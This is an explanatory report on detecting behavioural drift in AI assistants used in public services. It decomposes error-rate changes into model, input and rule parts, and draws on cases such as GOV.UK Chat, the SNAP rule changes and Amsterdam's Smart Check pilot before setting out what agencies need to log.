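# Detecting behavioural drift in AI assistants used in public services

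## What behavioural drift is and where it can enter a public service

Behavioural drift is a change from an earlier baseline in what an AI assistant does or how often it is right. "Assistant" here means the whole deployed system: a language model, the written instructions that steer it, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its settings. Public bodies use such assistants to answer questions about benefits, advise nurses who sort emergency patients by urgency, and help social workers get through long case files. The body that runs the service and answers for its decisions (the agency) normally tests the assistant before deploying it. The agency often buys the model from an outside company (the supplier). The test result covers one version of the assistant, one set of questions and the rules in force that month, all of which can change afterwards.

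The definition covers both changed behaviour and worse behaviour because either can occur without the other. An assistant's new answers may be at least as good as its old ones, and answers that stay the same can become wrong when the law changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for changed behaviour, the share of requests on which two successive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A figure above zero is a reason to inspect the affected requests rather than proof of a fault, since the new outcome may be better. The statistic also misses errors that don't change the kind of outcome, such as an answer that now gives the wrong payment rate, so Abbas and colleagues want it paired with scoring for correctness.

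Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) separates this run-to-run variability from progressive change over time. Only the progressive change counts as drift, but measuring it requires first knowing how much answers vary between runs.

### One request, from question to appeal

A claimant might ask an agency's AI assistant whether her housing support will change now that her adult son has moved back in. The questions the assistant receives can change over time, which is called an input shift. After a factory closure or the launch of a new benefit, for example, the people who write to the agency, and the things they ask, will differ from those in the test.

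The software then combines the claimant's question with standing instructions to the model. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from the British government's published guidance, has many adjustable parts around this step. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes rewriting the instructions, adding a routing stage in which the model separates greetings and requests for advice from questions it can answer, and building filters that act before and after the answer. An edit to any of these can change what she reads.

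Next, the assistant searches for relevant policy pages. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, reports that the search index contains about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, and changes daily. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index, so the source material for answers can change even when no engineer has changed the assistant. Pages can also lag behind the law. Caseworkers who tried a benefits chatbot from Nava PBC, an American company that builds software for government, raised this concern and wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer.

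Then the model writes the reply. DSIT lists the model it used as a version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. A dated version is a snapshot, which the supplier promises not to alter. The service has also changed supplier. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology, but by May 2026 the service ran on Anthropic's models under the same name.

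GOV.UK Chat stops at this point. It gives the user links to the source pages and makes no decisions. Other assistants advise a caseworker, who may or may not check the answer before deciding the claim. How carefully caseworkers check can change over months, with workload or with growing trust in the tool. Finally, the claimant may appeal, and a tribunal may interpret the rule differently from the agency's guidance. If that interpretation binds later cases, the rule has changed, just as if the regulation had been amended, and the same answer to the same question is wrong from then on.

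Drift can enter hospital triage at the same points, but here the inputs are patients' complaints and vital signs, the rules are a triage scale, and the person at the end is a nurse. Wong and Wong (2026), two emergency physicians in Hong Kong, propose an assistant that works alongside the nurse and flags doubtful or high-risk assignments. Errors here are more serious than a wrong letter because mis-triage, as Wong and Wong note, can delay care for the patients at highest risk. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most tests of language models for triage use simulated scenarios or curated datasets. A triage assistant may therefore enter service with a baseline that is a poor guide to its performance with real patients.

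In casework, staff want assistants to summarise long files or use them to check progress. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, ran language models over case notes at a large Canadian child welfare agency to see whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The tools could signal progress or deviation, but they missed case trajectories that call for a social worker's discretionary judgement. Two qualified people may disagree about how to read such cases, and without a settled correct answer, an agency will struggle to show that the assistant's error rate has changed.

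### The baseline

A pre-deployment evaluation is the set of tests used to decide whether to launch a system. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service combined automated tests against questions with known answers, expert reading of conversation logs, and attempts by security specialists to make the system misbehave. It set six criteria: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they address the question, factual accuracy, completeness, consistency, and the risk of inappropriate content. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* records that the pilots included manual review of more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.

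The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports accuracy of 76% at the earliest benchmark and 90% at the latest. Either figure could serve as a baseline, the behaviour against which the agency compares all later behaviour, but they come from different versions of the assistant. If a team kept 76% as its baseline and accuracy later fell from 90% to 80%, it would mistake the fall for an improvement. A usable baseline therefore includes a record of which version was tested, which questions were used, which date's rules applied, and who judged the answers.

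### Splitting a change in the error rate

Those conditions can go into a formula. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, define a model's performance as its average loss over a distribution of cases. For a public service it helps to write the rules in as well. Let f be the assistant, P the mix of inputs that reach it, and r the rules that fix the correct answer. The loss is 1 when the answer f(x) to an input x departs from what the rules require, r(x), and 0 when it agrees. The error rate is then

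R(f, P, r) = the average loss of f(x) against r(x), over inputs x drawn from P.

Write f₀, P₀ and r₀ for the test and f₁, P₁ and r₁ for live use. The difference R(f₁, P₁, r₁) − R(f₀, P₀, r₀) is the sum of these parts:

- **Model part:** R(f₁, P₀, r₀) − R(f₀, P₀, r₀)
- **Input part:** R(f₁, P₁, r₀) − R(f₁, P₀, r₀)
- **Rule part:** R(f₁, P₁, r₁) − R(f₁, P₁, r₀)

Each line changes one ingredient and holds the others fixed, and the intermediate terms cancel when the lines are added. Since f is the whole assistant, the model part includes edits to the instructions and the search index. The parts can offset each other. When a benefit rate rises and the index picks up the new page the same night, both the rules and the assistant have changed substantially, but the error rate stays level.

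The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published an early version of this idea in 1955. Her method splits the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to the rates within each group. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the relation between Kitagawa's method and a similar one from labour economics. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to predictive models. In its example, a tool trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method divides the drop between a different mix of people and a different relation between people's characteristics and employment. The second of these is the closest equivalent to a rule part. There is no model part,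 because the model stays fixed.

Cai and colleagues also point out that one can compare that relation only over cases that occur in both places. An agency faces the same limit whenever a new benefit starts. Questions about the benefit have no correct answer under the old rules, so the split above does not apply to them and the agency has to count them separately.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of the test questions are simple and 20% are hard, and the assistant gets 5% of the simple ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong. Its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In live use, half the questions are simple and half are hard, so the error rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Neither the model nor the rules have changed, so the whole 7.5-point increase comes from the change in inputs. Repeating the original test would still give an error rate of 10%.

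Now let the supplier replace the model with one that does better on hard questions and worse on simple ones.

| | Errors, simple questions | Errors, hard questions | Error rate on the test mix (80/20) | Error rate on the live mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Replacement model | 10% | 20% | 12% | 15% |

The error rate has risen from 10% in the original test to 15% in the present live service, and both the model and the inputs have changed in between. If the model change is counted first, the new model adds 2 percentage points and the new inputs add 3. If the input change is counted first, the new inputs add 7.5 points and the new model removes 2.5. Both calculations are correct, so whether the new model appears to have raised or lowered the error rate depends on which change is counted first.

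Zhang and colleagues deal with this dependence on order by using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order. In the example, the average attributes a reduction of 0.25 points to the model and a rise of 5.25 to the inputs. This split is fair as bookkeeping, but a service manager would be better served by the table. The near-zero figure for the model makes its replacement look unimportant, although the new model doubled the errors on simple questions and cut those on hard questions by a third.

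### Gap and drift

The 17.5% error rate could have arisen in two ways. If half the live questions were hard from the first day, the error rate has been 17.5% throughout, and the test used the wrong mix of questions. This is a test-live gap, not drift. Amsterdam found such a gap when Smart Check, a scoring tool for welfare applications, behaved differently in its live pilot than in its tests. If live use instead began with the same mix as the test, the error rate started at 10% and rose over a year because simple questions moved to a self-service page, which is drift caused by an input shift.

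An agency that first measures live errors at the end of the year will find 17.5% against 10% in both cases and cannot tell them apart. It also needs a measurement from the first weeks of live use, which then serves as a second baseline. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For a gap, the agency needs a more representative test and perhaps a second look at the decision to launch, while for drift it needs to find what changed after launch.

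### Staff behaviour

The formula covers only the assistant's own errors. Where a caseworker checks the assistant's answers, the decisions claimants receive can get worse even if the assistant doesn't change. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and caseworkers catch half of its mistakes and never reject a correct answer, 5% of decisions are wrong. If a year later they catch only one mistake in five, 8% of decisions are wrong, and no test of the assistant will explain the increase.

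*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, provides evidence that staff behaviour changes. They first ran a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, and estimate that the chatbot's responses improved accuracy by 40% on average. They then ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The trial showed participants the chatbot's responses, but in the pilot they had to open the tool themselves. About a third of those with access did not use it, and use declined over the course of the pilot. Hospitals may see a similar decline. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in an emergency department, found that adoption fell steadily over four weeks.

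Both studies were short, and falling use is different from careless checking. But falling use can still affect the assistant's error rate indirectly. If caseworkers stop asking about things they already know, the remaining questions are harder on average, and this change in inputs raises the error rate.

### What practitioners lack

Some agencies have a legal duty to monitor their AI systems, but that duty does not come with a method for doing so. The broadest survey of the practical obstacles is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on published literature and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for 33 staff of federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 participants from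 NIST's AI Consortium. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 items through attendees' suggestions and the papers' own citations. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and the papers into themes.

The result is a list of six kinds of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does the infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
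- human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the output transparent and of high quality?
- security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to laws, standards and directives?
- large-scale impacts: what are its wider effects on people?

Drift in the assistant falls under functionality, where the problems are basic. Rao and colleagues class setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning it is under-explored or lacks attention, and detecting degradation and drift as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle. They also list a shortage of reliable correct answers to check live outputs against and, across all six kinds, a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One workshop attendee asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Changes in staff behaviour belong to human factors, which took up a larger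 share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that research has neglected the subject.

These are the views of people who attended or wrote papers, many of them specialists with an interest in monitoring. Nobody counted how many agencies have a baseline or measured how much drift goes unnoticed. The survey is still fairly strong evidence that no common method exists, because the same complaint came from federal staff, outside experts and the literature. NIST has also drafted guidance on the tests themselves. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a guide to benchmark testing until the end of March 2026, and described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST released a draft framework for organisations that build their own evaluations, open for comment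 until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

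## Why live use departs from the test when nothing has been updated

An assistant can do worse in service than in its test even if nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the search index. In the earlier formula, f stays the same but P or r differs from what it was in the test. This difference can be present from the first day (a test-live gap) or develop later (drift).

### Different cases

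The 80/20 example showed how a shift towards harder questions raises the error rate. A change in the language of requests can have a similar effect. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tests Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with one set of symptoms, 30 times per condition, and reports that the model's emergency recommendations differ with the language of the request. The imaginary patient, aged 38, has had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The experiment uses these symptoms because they could indicate either a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull. The result therefore suggests that language can change the recommendation in a borderline case, but does not show how often this happens among ordinary patients. An agency that tests only in English would miss the effect.

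A test can also miss rare circumstances because it has too few questions. Suppose one question in 500 comes from someone who has recently left foster care. A random test set of 200 questions has a 67% chance of containing no such question, while a service that answers 10,000 questions a month will get about 20. Even if the test set includes one, a single answer provides almost no information about the error rate for that group.

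A different mix of cases doesn't always make an assistant much less accurate. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had members of the public describe their own symptoms to an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Most participants came through the Fitbit app, and another 1,509 came from a general panel of the US population. The two groups had markedly different illnesses, but the assistant's five possible diagnoses included the right one in 77.7% of cases in the Fitbit group and 72.6% in the panel, according to an automated scorer that used diagnoses the participants reported. Statistical tests can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but the agency still has to measure whether the error rate has changed.

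### A different base rate

The base rate is the share of cases that really are what a tool is looking for, such as claims with a serious mistake in them. Take a screening tool that catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. With a base rate b, the share of its flags that are right is

0.6b / (0.6b + 0.3(1 − b)).

For 1,000 applications this gives:

| | Half are true cases | 7% are true cases |
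|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 300 | 42 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 28 |
| Other cases wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 13% |
| Overall error rate | 35% | 31% |

The tool is the same in both columns. At the lower base rate, most of its flags are wrong, even though its overall error rate is slightly lower. An agency that tracked only the overall rate would record an improvement while its investigators spent most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

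The tool flags 60% of true cases and 30% of the others, so a flag doubles the odds that a case is true. If half of all cases are true, 67% of flags are right, but if only 7% are true, the odds rise from 7 to 93 to 14 to 93, and only 13% of flags are right. For 67% of flags to be right at the lower base rate, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of the other cases while still catching 60% of the true ones. Raising the score needed for a flag would reduce wrong flags but miss more true cases.

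Test designers often have good reason to include extra true cases. At a base rate of 7%, a random test of 200 would contain only about 14, too few to measure how many the tool catches. The mistake is to assume that the same share of flags will be correct in live use, without recalculating it from the live base rate. Even the corrected figure assumes that the 60% and 30% still hold, which they may not if the test cases came from files someone already considered suspicious. The same applies to a language-model assistant that marks messages as urgent.

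### How people describe their problems

Test questions tend to contain the facts needed to answer them, but people with a problem may not know which facts matter. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that measured how much this matters for medical self-triage. Doctors wrote the scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 British participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

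The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the journal publisher's news release, gives both sets of results:

| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The fall of some 60 percentage points in the first row is better known, but the second row matters more for triage. In that row, the models alone were wrong in 44% of cases, and accuracy fell a further 12 percentage points when people used them. A benchmark that scored only the diagnosis would have missed both problems.

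The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Gulf Today's *Artificial intelligence chatbots give bad health advice reveals new research* (2026) reports that two participants described the same life-threatening bleed on the brain. The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one with a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

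These participants were acting out a scenario rather than reporting their own symptoms, and the models are now old. The SymptomAI study avoids the first limitation. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of their assistant. One version let the user guide the conversation, and the other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or a minimum number of turns. Accuracy in those four was on average 27.57% higher than in the first. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the result may not hold for complaints that never reach a doctor. Still, it suggests that a good part of the loss comes from how the assistant conducts the conversation, which an agency can change.

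Newer models still tend to give advice before asking questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When given a short instruction to ask first, the models never did this. Even with the instruction, only one of the three began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. This patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. All three models asked questions of the patient who opened with "chest hurt", even without the instruction.

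This study ran each of four scripts only once per condition, so it shows that assistants can fail but doesn't estimate how often. It does suggest that a test set should include vague openings that sound harmless. An artificial test can also make an assistant look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the form of a test helps determine how often consumer health tools appear to fail. Live performance could therefore be better or worse than the test result.

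### Rules that change while the answers stay the same

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, limits some adults to three months of benefits in three years unless they work enough hours or qualify for an exemption. Two recent laws changed who falls under this limit. According to FRAC (2025), an anti-hunger advocacy group, it covered ages 18 to 49 until a 2023 law extended it to 54. That law also exempted veterans, homeless people and young adults who had left foster care. A law signed on 4 July 2025 ended those exemptions. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, explains in its memorandum to the states that the age exemption now begins at 65 and that caring for a child brings an exemption only if the child is under 14.

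The table applies these rules to four people who are out of work and have no other exemption.

| | Before the 2023 law | Under the 2023 law | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 | No limit | Three months | Three months |
| Aged 52, veteran | No limit | No limit | Three months |
| Aged 58 | No limit | No limit | Three months |
| Aged 40, homeless | Three months | No limit | Three months |

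An assistant that told the 58-year-old in early 2025 that no time limit applied was right. The same answer is now wrong, and it could lead her to lose her food benefits because she didn't look for work or training in time. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem. If the reference answers date from before the change, an assistant that gives the old answer gets full marks, and one that has picked up the new rule is marked wrong. For the homeless 40-year-old, an answer from before 2023 has become correct again.

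It can also be hard to say when an answer should change. The president signed the law in July, but USDA's detailed memorandum on exemptions, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), is dated 3 October. An assistant that relied on official guidance would have lacked those details for three months. USDA covered other parts of the law in separate guidance, such as *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Implementation of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, which includes the changes for non-citizens. Each reference answer therefore needs its own "valid until" date, rather than one date for the whole test set.

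An assistant can also apply a rule too early. Benefit Bull's *SNAP Work Requirements in 2026* (2026), a commercial guide, describes a proposed regulation on the work requirements that USDA published on 10 November 2026. The proposal is open for comment until 10 December and is not yet in effect. Higham's *Map shows where new food stamp rules could hit hardest* (2026) reports that USDA has also proposed to narrow a provision that 46 states use to extend eligibility. USDA estimates that up to 6.3 million people could lose benefits as a result by fiscal year 2029. An assistant that retrieves news stories or draft regulations might tell some of those people that they have already lost their entitlement.

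Rule changes also alter the questions people ask. Higham puts the number of SNAP recipients at just over 36 million in July 2026, down from about 41.6 million a year earlier. The work rules now apply to people who previously had no reason to ask about them. *She retired early to care for family* (Ludden, 2026) describes one early retiree whose plans the new requirements disrupted. An agency that sees more errors after such a reform will have to determine how many come from outdated answers and how many from a harder mix of questions.

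### Use beyond the tested purpose

Staff may also start using an assistant for something nobody tested. The SNAP Policy Navigator, which the non-profit Code for America is developing with Anthropic, answers caseworkers' policy questions. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) quotes a Code for America executive as saying that users get "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". But a busy caseworker could easily describe a whole household and ask whether it qualifies.

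A good score on policy questions would be a poor guide to whether the assistant can decide eligibility correctly. Suppose it gets 90% of single policy questions right, and an eligibility decision depends on five of them. If the errors are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time, even if it makes no mistakes about the household's facts. There is no evidence that caseworkers use the Navigator this way, though clinicians at the US veterans' health service do use general chat tools for clinical work. The agency has no baseline for such uses, so it can't tell whether performance has fallen.

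### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few public bodies have disclosed as much about a failed pilot as Amsterdam has about Smart Check, which was a predictive scoring model rather than a language model. City staff checked welfare applications for irregularities and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could request bank statements and visit homes. The city wanted a model to take over this first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a real problem.

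Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that calculated a risk score from 15 features and sent every application above 0.56 for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the features included the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims but not gender, age or nationality. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. This gap suggests that the training data contained far too many true cases, although the 7% is not the true base rate because staff wrongly flagged some people and missed others.

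The city then ran a pre-pilot. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The caseworkers' own mistakes, by contrast, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

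To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. In testing, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and the model appeared to select cases better than staff did. The city advertised both advantages in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register.

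The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, or April to July according to the register. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Investigations increased instead of falling, and were barely more likely than before to find a real problem. In late November, the city announced the end of the pilot.

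### What could explain the reversal

The ratio of wrongly flagged cases to missed cases was much higher in the pilot than before, which supports Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. This would explain the excess of investigations, since a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. One would expect this problem in a model trained on data with far too many true cases.

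The base rate explains the reversed bias less easily. A group's false positive share is the proportion of its applicants who are blameless multiplied by the rate at which those applicants are wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the original model give a false positive share of 13.70% for Dutch applicants and 17.68% for non-Dutch ones. The wrong-flag rates among blameless applicants were 25.86% and 43.88%. Dividing each group's share by its rate implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were blameless, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch.

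If reweighting equalised the false positive shares on data like these, a blameless non-Dutch applicant was still about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a blameless Dutch one. In live use nearly everyone in both groups is blameless, so the false positive shares should have moved towards that ratio, with non-Dutch applicants worse off. In the pilot, Dutch applicants were worse off instead. This rough calculation assumes that the two rates of wrong flags carried over to live use, but it suggests that something besides the base rate affected the result.

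Several things could explain why the pilot's results differed from the test's. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was applied to new applicants, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones in ways that the 15 features captured. The investigators' judgements could also have played a part. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and the pilot's pattern of errors, against women and Dutch nationals, matches the one found earlier among caseworkers, though that may be a coincidence.

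Chance could also explain the difference between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a ratio of 1.22 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.98 to 1.52, which includes 1 (no difference). If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the interval would be about 1.06 to 1.40, which excludes 1.

The pilot's design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The register supports Lighthouse, because it describes an employee checking applications after the model had flagged them, not screening the same intake independently. Without an independent screening, nobody can say whether caseworkers would have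 made similar mistakes with the same applicants that summer.

When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. These problems make it difficult to check whether the reweighted model's good result depended on which cases happened to be in the test set.

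A comparison group would have helped, but three months would probably still have been too short. If staff had screened a random half of the 1,600 applications in the old way and flagged the usual 7%, they would have flagged about 56. According to the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations find no wrongdoing, so roughly 30 of those flags would have been wrong, which is probably too few to compare errors between men and women. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which was reasonable given these numbers.

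## What an agency has to log

Amsterdam could not fully reconstruct its own Smart Check tests. An agency with a language-model assistant has more to track, because the model, the instructions and the documents may all have changed by the time someone asks why a claimant got a particular answer. To work out how much of a change in the error rate came from the model, the inputs and the rules, the agency has to know what each of them was at the time of every request.

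*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail, a dated log of every change to a system and who approved it. To study drift, an agency also needs a record of each request. The request record might show that the assistant used version 37 of its instructions to produce an answer, and the audit trail would show how that version differs from version 36 and why someone approved the change.

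### One complete record

In this invented example, a caseworker asks about the SNAP time limit. The third column shows what the agency could not see without that field.

| Field | Entry | Hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and request number | Case 48-2071, request 3 | Any link between answer and outcome |
| Model snapshot | Requested: snapshot of 1 December 2025. Answered: the same | A model change by the supplier |
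| Instructions | Version 37 | An edit to the instructions |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 0, reasoning effort medium | A change in randomness or in the work done per answer |
| Document index | Build of 2 March 2026 | A change in the available documents |
| Date of the rules applied | Rules in force on 3 March 2026 | A rule change |
| Input | "Client is 58, lives alone, lost her job in January, no health problems. Is her SNAP time-limited?" | An input shift |
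| Retrieved passages | Policy manual, "Time limits", last updated 1 October 2024 | Whether the search or the model caused an error |
| Answer | "No. The limit applies to adults aged 18 to 54." | A change in what the assistant tells people |
| What the worker saw, and when | Answer and source link, 3 March, 10:14:12. Link not opened | A decline in use or in checking |
| Worker's action and reason | Accepted at 10:14:31. No reason entered | A change in how often, and why, staff reject answers |
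| Final decision | Approved on 5 March without a time limit | A change in the errors that reach claimants |
| Appeal or return visit | 8 July: client returned after a reviewer stopped her benefits | A rise in errors that staff accepted |

The answer is wrong because the limit now applies up to age 64. The assistant repeated a page that had been correct until the 2025 law, so the error came from the documents, not the model. The caseworker accepted the answer after 19 seconds without opening the link, and the first sign of a problem came four months later.

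### Recording the fields correctly

A product name does not identify a specific model, since a supplier can release several snapshots under the same name. The model that answers can also differ from the one the agency's software requested. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software built to connect to one provider may reach models from another.

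The instructions and settings need their own fields because they can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. LeadDev, a news site for software engineers, reports that on 4 March the company had cut the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to make responses faster. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make the tool less wordy. In combination with other edits, this made its code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. A separate bug caused problems between these dates. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) describes them as changes to the product around the model, and they would not have appeared in a log that contained only the model's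 name.

The log should contain the value actually used for each setting, even when the agency leaves it at the default. A log that left default settings blank would not have shown the reasoning change, because its records for 3 March and 5 March would have looked the same. OpenTelemetry already provides named fields for sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

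An agency has to log the document index as well as the retrieved passages. In the SNAP example, the passage shows that the assistant read an old page, but only the index can show whether the search missed a newer one. GOV.UK Chat's index changes daily, so storing a full copy for every day would be wasteful. An agency can instead store each version of a page once, with the dates it was in the index. If an assistant searches the open web, the agency should save the text the assistant retrieves, because someone else may later change the page.

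An agency has to log the date whose rules apply to a question, which may differ from the date the question was asked. A caseworker may ask in March 2026 about a claim for June 2025, when the old SNAP age limit still applied. If the log doesn't show that the claim was for June 2025, a reviewer could apply the new limit and mark a correct answer as wrong.

An agency has to log the exact wording of the input. A log that recorded only "headache" would not show why two participants in the Oxford self-triage trial got opposite advice. The input also includes earlier messages in the conversation and anything the software adds from the case file.

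The log should record the complete text of the answer shown to the worker. If a filter altered the model's draft, the log should include both versions, since otherwise a change in the filter would look like a change in the model. The time between display and acceptance is harder to interpret, because 19 seconds may mean that the worker didn't check the answer or that she already knew the rule. But if the typical time falls from two minutes to 19 seconds over a year, the agency has a reason to look at how staff check answers. When a worker overrides an answer, the log should distinguish "no reason given" from a reason that the software failed to save, or a software fault could look like a change in staff behaviour.

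Standards bodies are working on a common list of what to log. The German standards body, DIN, published a draft of an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its contents page includes user requests, inputs outside the system's intended domain, model drift and human oversight among the triggers for a log entry. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June but was not yet complete.

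### Joining records from separate systems

No single system is likely to hold the whole record. The assistant's software has the settings and the answer, the case-management system has the decision, and an appeals office has the appeal. The case number links these records, but one claim can involve several questions, so each request also needs its own number. The software should copy the case number from the open file, because caseworkers will sometimes mistype it or leave it out.

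Ojewale and colleagues extend the idea to records held by different organisations. They give each model and each deployment a stable identifier, so that a supplier's record of an update can be linked to an agency's record of complaints. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses an assistant to draft visit notes. When the hospital notices delayed follow-ups, it needs to know which version drafted the affected notes and how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits. If the supplier won't share its full log, it can publish a signed reference containing the version number and a hash (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file is altered).

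Some records will fail to join, and the agency should count them. If paper claims fail to join more often than online ones, the joined data describe mainly online claimants, and a later improvement in joining paper claims could look like drift. An anonymous public chatbot has no case numbers, so its operator can connect the questions within one session but usually can't find out what happened to the person afterwards.

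Appeals and return visits also take time to arrive. By August, appeals against March decisions have had five months to arrive, while those against July decisions have had only one month. A chart of appeals by month of decision would therefore suggest that the assistant had recently improved. To avoid this, the agency can compare each month's decisions after the same interval, say four months.

Ojewale and colleagues make their audit trail hard to alter by including in each entry a hash of the one before it. If someone later edits an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recompute every hash, so an outside body should hold a copy of the latest one. The method can't detect a change that nobody recorded, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that a reliable order of events does not prove that one caused another. They built working software to show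 that such logging is practical, but did not test whether it helps an agency find drift.

### The model's written reasoning

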